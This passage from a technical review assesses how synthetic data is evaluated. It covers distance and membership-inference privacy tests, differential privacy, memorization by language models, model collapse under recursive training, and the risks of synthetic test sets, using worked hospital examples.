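2. finds the distance from that training record to its own nearest neighbour in the training data;
3. counts the synthetic record as authentic if it is further from the training record than that neighbour is.

The score is the share of authentic records. The copying generator scores 0, but a perfect generator doesn't score 1. A synthetic record fails whenever it and its nearest training record are each other's nearest neighbours, which often happens when records are drawn independently. The chance of failing is about two thirds for a single continuous column and falls towards one half as columns are added. Fresh real data therefore scores between about 0.33 and 0.5, while random noise far from all the data scores 1.

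The data-copying test of Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) uses held-out data. The evaluator divides the space of records into regions and finds the distance from each synthetic and each held-out record to its nearest training record. The evaluator then runs a rank test in each region to check whether the synthetic distances tend to be smaller. The score, C_T, is a weighted average of the regional results. It is around 0 for a perfect generator, strongly negative if synthetic records are too close to the training data, and strongly positive if they are too far from it.

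| Measure | Omitting generator | Copying generator | Fresh real sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical matches in 10,000 records | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Chance of passing the DCR test | about 50% | 0% | about 50% |
| Authenticity | about 0.33 to 0.5 | 0 | about 0.33 to 0.5 |
| C_T | about 0 | strongly negative | about 0 |

All of these measures easily detect the copying generator, which copies every record exactly. Real image generators are a harder test. Stein and colleagues found that most of the generators they tested on CIFAR10 had memorized some training images. They computed authenticity and C_T for these generators, then repeated the calculation with test images instead of training images. No generator could have memorized the test images, so a good measure of memorization should have changed a lot, but both scores stayed almost the same.

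They suggest that authenticity mostly responds to image quality, while C_T mostly responds to a lack of variety. This fits how the scores work. Unrealistic images are far from all the training images, so they count as authentic. If a generator produces only typical images, they fall where training images are close together, so the measured distances are short even if the generator copies nothing.

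For images, Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with a calibrated distance that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2023. This measure divides the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image by the average distance to a larger group of nearby training images. Calibration is needed because a plain picture, such as a bird against an empty sky, is close to many others without copying any of them. A very low ratio indicates a likely copy, which a person then checks.

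This method revealed no conclusive pixel-level copies in the ImageNet, face or bedroom experiments. Some generated images reproduced the content of a training image without matching its pixels, but these made up under 0.5% of the output of one large ImageNet model. The method is laborious, needs tuning for each dataset, and may miss images that combine parts of several training images.

### Membership inference

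A membership inference attack measures leakage by trying to exploit it. The attacker has a target person's record and a synthetic table, and tries to work out whether the generator trained on that record. The strongest attacks on tables use shadow models, which are practice copies of the generator:

1. The attacker collects other records from the same population and assembles many practice training sets, half of which include the target.
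2. The attacker trains the generator on each set and produces a synthetic table from it.
3. For each table, the attacker counts how many synthetic records match the target on various random subsets of columns.
4. A classifier learns to predict from these counts whether the target was in the training set.
5. The attacker applies the classifier to the table under attack.

An attack's AUC is the probability that the attack scores a table made with the target higher than one made without it. DCR detects a leak only if the leak shows up as a short distance between records, but the classifier can learn any pattern in the counts that reveals the target's presence.

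Yao and colleagues used such attacks to check the distance tests. They paired each of three generators with each of three tables: the Adult table, records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and a sample of the UK census. The generators were IndHist, the simplest, which fills each column independently; BayNet, which models relations between columns with a network of probabilities; and CTGAN. In each of the nine set-ups, they attacked 100 unusual records, which tend to be the easiest targets.

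In seven of the nine set-ups, every synthetic dataset passed all three distance tests. The other two both used BayNet, and 12% of datasets failed on the census table and 0.4% on the bank table. Yet in most of the nine set-ups, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on many of the records. Dropping the failed census datasets made no meaningful difference to the attack's success on that table.

Attacking only unusual records might exaggerate the risk, so they also attacked all 1,000 training records in the set-up that combined BayNet with Adult. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200, although every dataset had passed. Each AUC came from 1,000 synthetic datasets, so chance alone would rarely move it more than 0.04 from 0.5. Every dataset still passed the DCR test when they replaced the 5th percentile with any other from 0 to 10.

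Some developers use the average DCR to compare how private different generators are. In the same set-up, it had no relation to how well the attack worked on a record. Results were similar for two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. All 20 of their datasets passed the DCR test, but an attacker with access to the model could identify over 20% of the training records with no false alarms in every TabDDPM dataset and in more than half of the ClavaDDPM ones. The correlations between average DCR and the attack's success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, but with only ten datasets per model, they are weak evidence for or against a relationship.

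### One person's birthplace

The most exposed record in the nine set-ups shows why distance can fail. It belonged to the only person in the Adult table whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced when trained on the record, and in none of those it produced without it. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the country appeared would therefore achieve an AUC of 0.96. The shadow-model attack, which had to learn the pattern from examples, reached 0.94.

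All of these datasets passed the distance tests. Distance to closest record (DCR) gives each categorical column the same weight, so a match on native country counts no more than a match on sex. The synthetic people from the Netherlands differed from the real one in other columns, and other synthetic records were closer to that person.

A generator can leak such a value without copying any record. Suppose a generator fills each column independently, as IndHist does, and produces 1,000 records from 1,000 real ones. A country that appears in only one real record would appear in 63% of the synthetic tables, by the same calculation as for the bootstrap. The other values in the synthetic rows with that country would be drawn independently of it.

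These attacks generously assume that the attacker knows the target's whole record, knows which generator was used and has plenty of similar data. The birthplace rule requires much less information, but it works so well only because just one person in the Adult table was born in the Netherlands. Many people in the United States were born there, so an outsider who saw that birthplace in a synthetic table would learn that one of them was probably in the data, but not which one. In a table from a small town or a rare-disease clinic, there might be only one candidate. The training sets were also small, and one person usually has less influence on a generator trained on more data.

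### The case for distance tests

Defenders of distance tests can reply that they still catch gross copying. Yao and colleagues accept that the tests detect data that consists mostly of copies. Scassola and colleagues tested this with tables in which a known share p of the training records appeared unchanged and the rest were new real records. On their version of the DCR test, every copied training record counts as closer to the synthetic data, and so do about half of the others, which gives

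expected score = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

If 20% of the records were copies, the score would be 60% instead of 50%. In the experiment, the DCR score rose with the share of copies as this formula predicts.

This is a favourable case for the test, since the records that weren't copies were real and had no errors to offset the copying. Still, the test takes less than a second and can catch a serious mistake, such as a generator that outputs its training table. A table that fails badly should not be released, but passing is very little evidence that a table is safe.

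The choice of distance test also matters. When Scassola and colleagues tested BayNet on Adult with 1,000 training records, its DCR score was 76%, a clear warning of copying. In the study by Yao and colleagues, every dataset from the same combination passed the 5th-percentile rule. Differences in BayNet's settings may explain part of the discrepancy, but the rule seems to be a particularly insensitive way to use DCR.

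### Cheaper attacks

Shadow-model attacks require a lot of computing and data. Scassola and colleagues had to train a generator 1,200 times to attack a single record, and needed extra data 20 to 74 times the size of the generator's own training set. These attacks took about 865 of the 882 hours of computing in their experiments. A hospital that trained a generator on most of its single table of 10,000 patients would hardly have enough data left to run such an attack.

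Their alternative, ReMIA, trains the generator only twice. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Split the real records at random into two halves.
2. Train the generator on each half and produce a synthetic table from each.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic tables apart, and continue until it has nearly memorized them.
4. Use the classifier to guess which half each real record came from.

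Both halves come from the same population, so if a generator learned only general patterns, its output would give no clue to which half it was trained on, and the AUC would be about 0.5. A higher AUC means the synthetic tables contain information about the particular people in the training data. The evaluator can also let the two training sets share some records, so that each is closer in size to the full table.

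The tests covered 11 generators on three tables. ReMIA scored above 0.5 in every repetition for 24 of the 33 combinations, DOMIAS for 22 and DCR for 3. DOMIAS, an attack that needs less computation than ReMIA, looks for places where synthetic records are unexpectedly dense. Most combinations had four repetitions, and with no leakage all four would exceed 0.5 about 6% of the time, so about two of ReMIA's 24 detections are likely to be false alarms.

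But ReMIA averages over all records, so it can miss a leak that affects only a few people. The shadow-model attack on the most unusual record in each table detected a risk in 19 of the 21 combinations tested, and its scores had no significant correlation with ReMIA's. For CTGAN on a table of California housing data, ReMIA's AUC was 0.51 and the attack's was 0.87. The AUCs were similar, at 0.52 and 0.88, for the generator from Aindo, the synthetic data company where all three researchers work. ReMIA is useful for comparing generators, but a low score doesn't mean the most unusual people in the data are safe.

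### Differential privacy

Tests can only find leaks that someone has thought to look for, or that a particular attack can exploit. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack could achieve. Ponomareva and colleagues give the standard definition. A procedure M for producing synthetic data is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

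Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, which practitioners usually set below 1 divided by the number of records. The copying generator outputs a patient's record with probability 0.63 if the patient is in the training data and 0 otherwise, so it meets this limit only if δ is at least 0.63, far above 0.0001.

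When δ is 0, the definition also caps membership inference. Nnona (2026), in *CoRTeC*, gives the limit on an attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate:

largest possible gap = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

| ε | Largest possible gap | Highest accuracy if half the targets are members | Rating by Ponomareva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | strong |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | reasonable |
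| 10 | 0.9999 | 99.995% | reasonable |

At an ε of 10, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. Scassola and colleagues tested PrivBayes, a private version of BayNet, at this setting, and the attack on the most unusual record had an AUC of 0.51 on Adult but 0.83 on the California table. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend adding practical attacks as a check in this range and consider them essential above it. Real attacks often achieve far less than the guarantee allows. Nnona generated synthetic records from noisy counts of the Adult table, released at an ε of 2, and the largest gap any of four attacks achieved was 0.035, against a limit of 0.76.

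The guarantee reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. In Nnona's method, the noise on the size of each group had a standard deviation of about 35, because the total privacy budget had to cover many other counts. That hardly matters for a group of 762 people, but the same noise would push a count of the hospital's 100 rare patients below 60 or above 140 about a fifth of the time. The loss can be small for large groups. Models trained on Nnona's best synthetic data for Adult had AUCs within 0.02 of those for models trained on a real sample of the same size, though no sample had more than 1,000 rows.

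The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers one row and a patient has five hospital visits in separate rows, the ε for the whole patient is five times as high. The guarantee does not fully protect a secret that appears in several people's records, such as a password that one colleague emails to others.

The software can also break the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that training code often shuffles the data in a way that doesn't match the privacy calculation, which can make the true ε up to four times the stated one. The list of allowed categories can also leak information about individuals. Nnona's research code read this list from the training data, where only one person's row contained "Holland-Netherlands", so any release made without that row would have lacked the category. The published version requires the data holder to declare the list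 in advance.

### Language models

When the generator is a language model, it may copy records from data that the evaluator doesn't have. Nnona gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash the column names of the Adult table, but none of its data, and asked for rows. About 70% of the rows it wrote were exact copies of the first 25 rows of the public file, which the model had evidently memorized in training.

TSTR barely reflected the copying. A random forest trained on 300 synthetic rows had an AUC of 0.850 on real data, compared with 0.870 for one trained on a real sample of the same size. Fidelity metrics did detect a problem, because a few rows repeated many times represent the population poorly. The average total variation distance over single columns was 0.148, compared with 0.043 for the real sample. When Nnona gave the same model differentially private counts to match, its output included none of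 the memorized rows.

A hospital that used a language model in this way could compare the output with its own patients' records and find no copies, even if the model had reproduced records from somewhere else. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because the hospital's guarantee covers only the hospital's data, not what the model learned before.

In ordinary prose, a leak is more likely to be a detail than a whole document. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of customers who talk to a banking assistant. One customer's account number may come up in several conversations, so protecting each conversation separately may not stop a model from memorizing it. If a synthetic conversation included that number but was otherwise new, its distance to the nearest real conversation would probably look normal.

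They recommend protecting all of a customer's conversations as a single unit, and replacing names and account numbers with random realistic ones before training. Automatic tools miss some of these details, so they recommend replacement in addition to differential privacy rather than instead of it. They also say that releasing synthetic text is safer than releasing the model that generated it, since outsiders can keep prompting a model until it repeats something from its training data.

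## Training on model output over several generations

In model collapse, models get worse over several generations because each one trains on the previous one's output and learns its errors. The scores in the previous sections reflect this decline at very different speeds, and some hardly change.

### Loss by chance

Rare cases can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose 1% of records belong to some category and a generator draws 100 records. The chance that none belongs to the category is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model trained only on those 100 records would then give the category a probability of zero, and so would every later model in the series. If each new model is trained only on 100 records drawn from the previous one, the chance that the category has disappeared is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

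The category's average share over many such series stays at 1%, because its share grows in the few series where it survives. Developers of large models can't afford to train many series and average the results, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) seems right to define collapse by what probably happens in a single series.

The hospital's copying generator is the same process with 10,000 records. If the hospital trained each new copying generator on the last one's output, the rare group would have an even chance of disappearing within about 290 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise concludes that forgetting is slow for simple distributions when samples are large. But in any large sample, a record that appears only once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. After ten generations,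 only about 1,580 of the original 10,000 patients would remain.

Numerical columns lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose each generator fits a Gaussian distribution to n values by maximum likelihood and draws n new values for the next one. The fitted variance is on average 1 − 1/n times the true one, because the fit measures spread around the sample's own mean. After t generations,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

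With 100 values, 90% of the variance remains after ten generations and 37% after 100. With 10,000 values, 99.9% remains after ten.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average variance but doesn't prevent the loss of variance in a typical series. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. With 100 values, a typical series keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations, while a few series with very large variances keep the average at 100% of the original.

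### Loss from sampling settings

Sampling settings can remove rare cases much faster than chance does. Many developers use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the hospital's generator has learned that 99% of patients are common and 1% have the rare disease. With p set to 0.95, it would never generate a patient with the rare disease, so even a perfectly trained model would become the omitting generator. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as cutting off the tail and shows that a finite training sample has a similar effect.

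Temperature is a gentler setting. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, the rare group's share falls from 1% to 0.32% in the first synthetic dataset, 0.08% in the second and 0.01% in the third.

Image generators have comparable settings that trade variety for quality, such as the truncation setting in BigGAN. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) represents these settings by multiplying the variance of each generation's samples by a factor λ. With λ = 0.8, the expected variance after ten generations is 0.8^10, or about 11% of the original, regardless of how many samples each generation contains.

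### Replacing data and accumulating it

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write the next 64 tokens after each passage, and trained the next model on that output. Later models did worse on real text, but only slightly worse when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data. The size of the loss without real data is unclear, because the paper describes it as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" but gives the first model's perplexity as 34. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, and this probably caused some of the narrowing in the models' output.

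Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar decline in image generators. Keeping a fixed set of real images and adding synthetic ones slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With enough new real images in each generation, quality and variety stopped falling.

In both studies, most experiments discarded each generation's synthetic data after using it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data in this way with accumulating it, so that each new model trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test loss rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so they also tested a training set that grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Performance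 still declined, though more slowly than under replacement.

Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. Let d be the number of input columns, T the number of records added per generation and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. The first model's expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, each new model inherits the last one's error and adds an independent error of the same size, so after n generations the total is n × E₁. Under accumulation, batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise has a weight of 1/i, which adds 1/i² to the squared error:

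error under accumulation = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Generation | Replacement | Synthetic data only, growing amount | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The values are multiples of E₁, and those in the third column are approximate. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), extends the contrast from averages to individual series. With three or more input columns, the error grows without limit with probability 1 under replacement, but settles down under accumulation.

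A rare group can be lost even when the average error stays bounded. If the hospital keeps its 10,000 real records and adds nine batches of 10,000 from the generator that omits rare patients, the 100 rare patients are still in the data, but their share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in an image generator trained on photographs of faces. Under accumulation, it still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Its test error also rose, although much more slowly than under replacement.

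### Eight definitions

Researchers disagree about whether such results count as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Each one calls for a different kind of score:

| Definition of collapse | Scores that could detect it |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data rises catastrophically | Test loss, perplexity, FID |
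| Average loss rises at all | The same scores, with a baseline trained on real data |
| Average loss grows without limit | The same scores over many generations |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | Variance, diversity scores |
| Additional data improves the model less than before | Test loss at several sizes of training set |
| Whole groups vanish or merge | Recall, coverage, counts by group |
| The tail vanishes | Counts of rare cases, tail scores |
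| The model invents data unlike anything real | Precision, fact checks |

The same experiment can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of StyleGAN2 face generators on the real photographs plus a growing pool of synthetic ones. FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the generators had become worse than one trained on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse because FID had stopped rising.

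The OPT-125m experiment is just as ambiguous. In an earlier version of that study, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity did not grow without limit. However, the later models also wrote text that the first model would never have produced, which meets the last definition in the table.

Even a theorem can support different interpretations. In the Gaussian example with the corrected variance, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this happens because the mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. Ott shows that the distance levels off in almost every individual series, since the mean stops moving once the variance has shrunk. The average grows without limit because of a few unusual series.

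### Which scores move first

The hospital example shows how several scores change during the same decline. Suppose each generator reproduces both groups of patients perfectly but samples between them at a temperature of 0.8, and the next generator trains only on that output. The loss in the table is the average −log p over real patients, where p is the probability that a model trained on the given dataset assigns to the patient's true disease status.

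| Dataset | Rare patients in 10,000 | Loss on disease status | Precision | Coverage, k = 5 | Squared Fréchet distance, blood marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.969 | 0 |
| Synthetic 1 | 32 | 0.061 | 1 | 0.967 | 0.007 |
| Synthetic 2 | 8 | 0.073 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Synthetic 3 | 1 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.016 |
| Synthetic 4 | 0 | 0.112 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.016 |

These are expected values, so they leave out sampling noise. Precision never changes, because every synthetic patient is realistic. Coverage changes too little to cause alarm. The loss on disease status rises steadily, but if the other columns contributed a loss of 10, the total would rise by only about 0.3% by the third dataset.

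The count of rare patients is the clearest warning sign, because it falls by two thirds in the first dataset. The Fréchet distance also changes immediately, but it levels off by the third dataset because almost no rare patients remain. A plateau in FID is therefore weak evidence that a series of generators has become stable.

The order is different if the hospital repeatedly retrains the copying generator. After ten generations there are still about 100 rare records on average, and the blood marker keeps 99.9% of its variance. But coverage falls from 0.914 after one generation to about 0.70 after five and 0.52 after ten, as the records come from fewer and fewer patients. An evaluator who only counted rare records would probably miss this decline.

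Experiments on image generators also show scores moving in opposite directions. Alemohammad and colleagues tracked FID, precision and recall over five generations of StyleGAN2 faces and handwritten digits, using only synthetic data after the first generation. With unbiased sampling, all three scores got worse. When sampling was biased towards quality over variety, precision improved, so a developer who tracked only precision would have thought the generator was improving. But recall fell faster than with unbiased sampling, and FID still got worse. By the tenth generation, the digits from biased sampling still looked real but had a recall of about zero.

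*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) reports the same three scores for digits and faces. The scores worsened over five generations of training on only synthetic data but stayed stable when data accumulated. This supports accumulation, but stable scores might not reveal the loss of a detail like glasses, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues noticed by looking at the faces.

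For text, average perplexity can hide two opposite changes. Shumailov and colleagues used their first model to score the text that later models wrote. More and more passages were ordinary, with low perplexity, while a small number were stranger, with much higher perplexity than anything in the earlier output. These changes partly cancel in an average, but a histogram shows both.

None of these studies set an alarm threshold for each score in advance and recorded which score crossed its threshold first. Several also report their scores mainly as graphs, so they are better evidence for the direction of each change than for its exact timing.

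### From new images to copies

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models trained repeatedly on their own output go from producing new images to copying their training images. The experiments started with between 1,024 and 32,768 small photographs from CIFAR10, and the models' output replaced the training data in each generation. The average DCR (distance to closest record), used to measure copying, fell almost exponentially over the generations, but more slowly with larger training sets. With only 1,024 images, the models copied from the start.

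The images had gathered into many tight clusters, although the overall range of the data stayed fairly stable. Variance was therefore a poor measure of the change, and entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, was much better. Shi and colleagues estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring training images and found a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying score.

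That correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because both measures depend on distances to nearest neighbours. If the training images are closer together, even a new image from the same distribution will be closer to one of them. The side-by-side pictures are more convincing, because they show the later models' output closely matching individual training images.

The copied images were synthetic, so an evaluator who compared a late generation's output only with the original photographs might find no copies. The test has to compare each generation's output with that generation's training data.

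FID was a poor measure of variety in one of these experiments. Shi and colleagues generated handwritten digits with and without guidance, which makes images clearer but less varied. By the eighth generation, the guided images of each digit had become nearly identical, yet the guided images had a better FID than the unguided ones (66.2 against 74.4).

They also tried choosing training images that were far apart. In one comparison, where the models trained on a sample of all the real and synthetic images accumulated so far, this improved FID at the eighth generation from 75.7 to 44.7. But the method tends to choose real images, because the synthetic ones are crowded together. On faces, 65% of the images it chose at the eighth generation were real, compared with 12.5% under random choice. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using more real data.

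### Fluent text with wrong facts

A language model can lose facts while its writing remains fluent. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this decline in three stages, ending with a model that is "confidently wrong". This is a workshop paper, and its stages may not apply to other models or training methods. But the pattern is plausible, because grammar appears in every document while a particular fact may appear in only a few. Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any rare fact, so it can miss this loss. To detect it, a developer would need to test the model on a fixed list of questions about uncommon facts.

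Some researchers try to detect synthetic text before training on it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines three signs into a score: a smaller vocabulary, fewer rare word sequences, and unusually close agreement among three small language models about how predictable each document is. The score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when the text came from held-out families of generators. This small preprint does not show that removing synthetic text prevents collapse, because models trained on the contaminated text showed no loss of accuracy and the synthetic text came from a single generation or from hand-written templates.

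### How much real data is enough

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study training data that grows by a fixed ratio of new human data to synthetic data. Their equation gives the point where the two influences balance. For the hospital's rare group, at a temperature of 0.8, the results are:

| Real share of new data | Rare patients per 10,000 at the balance point |
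|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 50% | 58 |
| 90% | 93 |

These figures assume that models learn their training data exactly. Even a small share of real data keeps the group from vanishing, but when half the data is real, the group is still little more than half its true size. The share of real data a developer needs depends on how much of the tail they need to keep.

Marchi and colleagues also derive a ratio of real to synthetic data that guarantees stability, and it rises steeply as the rarest outcome becomes rarer. They conclude that models need more human data than earlier work implied. However, their condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a 1% group, with a temperature of 1 and no training error, the condition requires more than 20,000 real records per synthetic one. Under their own equation, the group's share in that case returns to the correct value with any positive amount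 of new real data.

Their criticism of Euclidean distance, the usual measure, is more persuasive. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes, and two distributions are each spread evenly over a different half of them. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but the Euclidean distance between their lists of probabilities is only 0.02. An earlier guarantee used Euclidean distance, so a model could satisfy it and still hardly overlap with the human data.

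*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data eventually fails. The result on accumulation is different, even though the real share also shrinks towards zero. This is probably because accumulation keeps the older synthetic data too, so each new batch has less and less influence.

Filtering could reduce the need for real data. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proposes that a model keep only the outputs it is confident about, and proves under its assumptions that this can prevent collapse even with no new real data. But models are often less confident about rare cases, so the filter may remove too many of them. Suppose the hospital's filter accepts 95% of common patients and 50% of rare ones. The rare share would fall from 1% to 0.53% after one generation and 0.04% after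 five, even if every accepted record were realistic. A hospital using such a filter should check the acceptance rate separately for each group.

### Laboratory loops and actual training

Most of these experiments differ greatly from how large commercial models are trained. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that in a realistic study, computing power should grow, the data should grow and improve, synthetic data should accumulate alongside real data, and the share of real data should fall. Experiments that replace all the training data in each generation meet almost none of these conditions.

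The experiments that favour accumulation aren't fully realistic either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used small models, and their real data consisted of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such simple, uniform text has a much smaller tail of rare content to lose than web text does.

Some features of these loops exist in practice. For example, OpenAI lists three of its earlier models among the generators of GPT-6 Astra's training data. But that data also includes material that no model wrote, and developers can select and filter synthetic text before using it. Many synthetic documents are rewritten versions of real web pages, as in the data for Arcee's Trinity model, and a rewrite can preserve a rare fact that the generator would never have produced without the original page. None of the experiments described here combines all these conditions.

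Schaeffer and colleagues expect that under realistic conditions average performance will not collapse, but models will lose an unknown amount of the tail. This seems reasonable, although some of them also worked on the accumulation study and so are partly assessing their own results. They also calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse by chance alone, but rare facts can vanish much sooner.

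### Monitoring a series of models

Evaluators should compare every generation with the original held-out data rather than with the previous generation. In the temperature example, the squared Fréchet distance between the third synthetic dataset and the real data is 0.016. The distance between the second and third synthetic datasets is about 0.00007, below the 0.0006 typical of two real samples of 10,000. An evaluator who compared only those two synthetic datasets would miss that the rare group had almost disappeared.

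The test conditions also need to stay the same. *SIGMA* (2026) gives every model the same prompts and sampling settings, and converts the output to embeddings with a fixed network. In one experiment, each generation restarted from the same base model and trained on a mixture of real and new synthetic text. The embeddings still contracted slowly but steadily over 50 generations. Restarting from the base model did not fully prevent the decline, because the synthetic data itself was changing.

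Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, suggest watching for falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare names and subjects. Their preprint does not test how early each sign appears. There is still no standard set of measures. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, attribute part of the disagreement between studies to inconsistent measures, and are developing a shared framework called collapsebench.

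A sensible minimum for the hospital would be to count the rare patients, measure coverage, and check for copies of each generator's own training data. The hospital should also keep its held-out records out of every generation's training data, not just the first.

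## Synthetic data as a test set

Developers generate test sets when their real ones are too small, too private, or so widely published that models may have seen the answers in training. Some need an accurate score. For example, a hospital might only use a diagnostic model if it is right for 95% of patients. Others are choosing between models and only need the test to rank them correctly.

Training data doesn't have to meet either requirement. Repainting images in the styles of artworks made them better for training classifiers, as described earlier, but a classifier's accuracy on such images would be weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

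*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* evaluates synthetic intensive-care records for both training and testing. In one task, predicting deaths, a model trained on records from a diffusion generator called TimeDiff had an AUC within 0.003 of one trained on real patients. But when the researchers tested a model trained on real records on TimeDiff's records (the TRTS procedure), its AUC differed from its score on real records by 0.019, about six times as much. They suggest that generators smooth over rare patterns, and that a model can adapt to this during training but not afterward. TimeDiff's records were also the hardest for a classifier to tell from real ones, yet a generator the researchers had tuned for testing gave more accurate test scores overall.

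A test set must also contain questions hard enough to show differences between the models being compared. Suppose one model beats another by 10 points on real questions, and a generated test replaces half of those questions with ones that both models always answer correctly. The gap falls to about 5 points, and the evaluator needs about twice as many questions to detect it. If the easy questions replace all the questions on which the models differ, the gap disappears.

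### A reversed ranking

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models that predict whether a treatment will work. Model X is right for 95% of common patients and 90% of patients with the rare disease. Model Y is right for 95.2% and 50%. On real patients, X is better:

X = 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 90% = 94.95%

Y = 0.99 × 95.2% + 0.01 × 50% = 94.75%

The omitting generator produces only common patients, so on its test set X scores 95% and Y scores 95.2%. The hospital would choose Y, which does no better than a coin flip for patients with the rare disease. X's score is only 0.05 percentage points too high, and Y's only 0.45.

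A generator can also cause this by underrepresenting the group. Y scores higher whenever rare patients make up less than about 0.5% of the test set, half their true share.

The next table adds sampling noise. It assumes that for 3% of common patients exactly one of the models is right, and that the models' errors on rare patients are independent.

| Test set of 10,000 records | Expected score of X | Expected score of Y | Chance that Y leads |
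|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh real sample | 94.95% | 94.75% | about 14% |
| Copying generator | 94.95% | 94.75% | about 22% |
| Omitting generator | 95.00% | 95.20% | about 88% |

Scores on the copying generator's data are noisier than scores on a fresh sample because its 10,000 records come from only about 6,300 patients. The figures in its row also apply only if neither model trained on those patients. If Y had, it could outscore the other model by memorizing their records.

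Generating more records makes the omitting generator's result worse. With 100,000 records, Y would lead almost every time, and the hospital would have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer.

A small total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions limits the error in test results. If the distance is measured over whole records, including the correct answers, a model's accuracy on synthetic data can differ from its accuracy on real data by at most that distance, and the measured gap between two models can be wrong by at most twice that distance. The omitting generator's distance is 0.01, so testing on its data can't reverse a lead of more than two percentage points. But the gap between the best models is often smaller than that, and nobody can calculate this distance for a collection of exam questions.

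### Valid questions that are too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tried to recreate two reading tests that people had carefully written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both include sets of slightly altered passages or questions, so a model can't do well by matching words.

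The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the same kind of Wikipedia passages and improved the prompts over many rounds. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. One of the researchers judged 73% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students then compared generated and original items without knowing which were which, and often preferred the generated ones for following the guidelines more closely.

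Gill and colleagues then tested five models on valid items only. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score for DROP.

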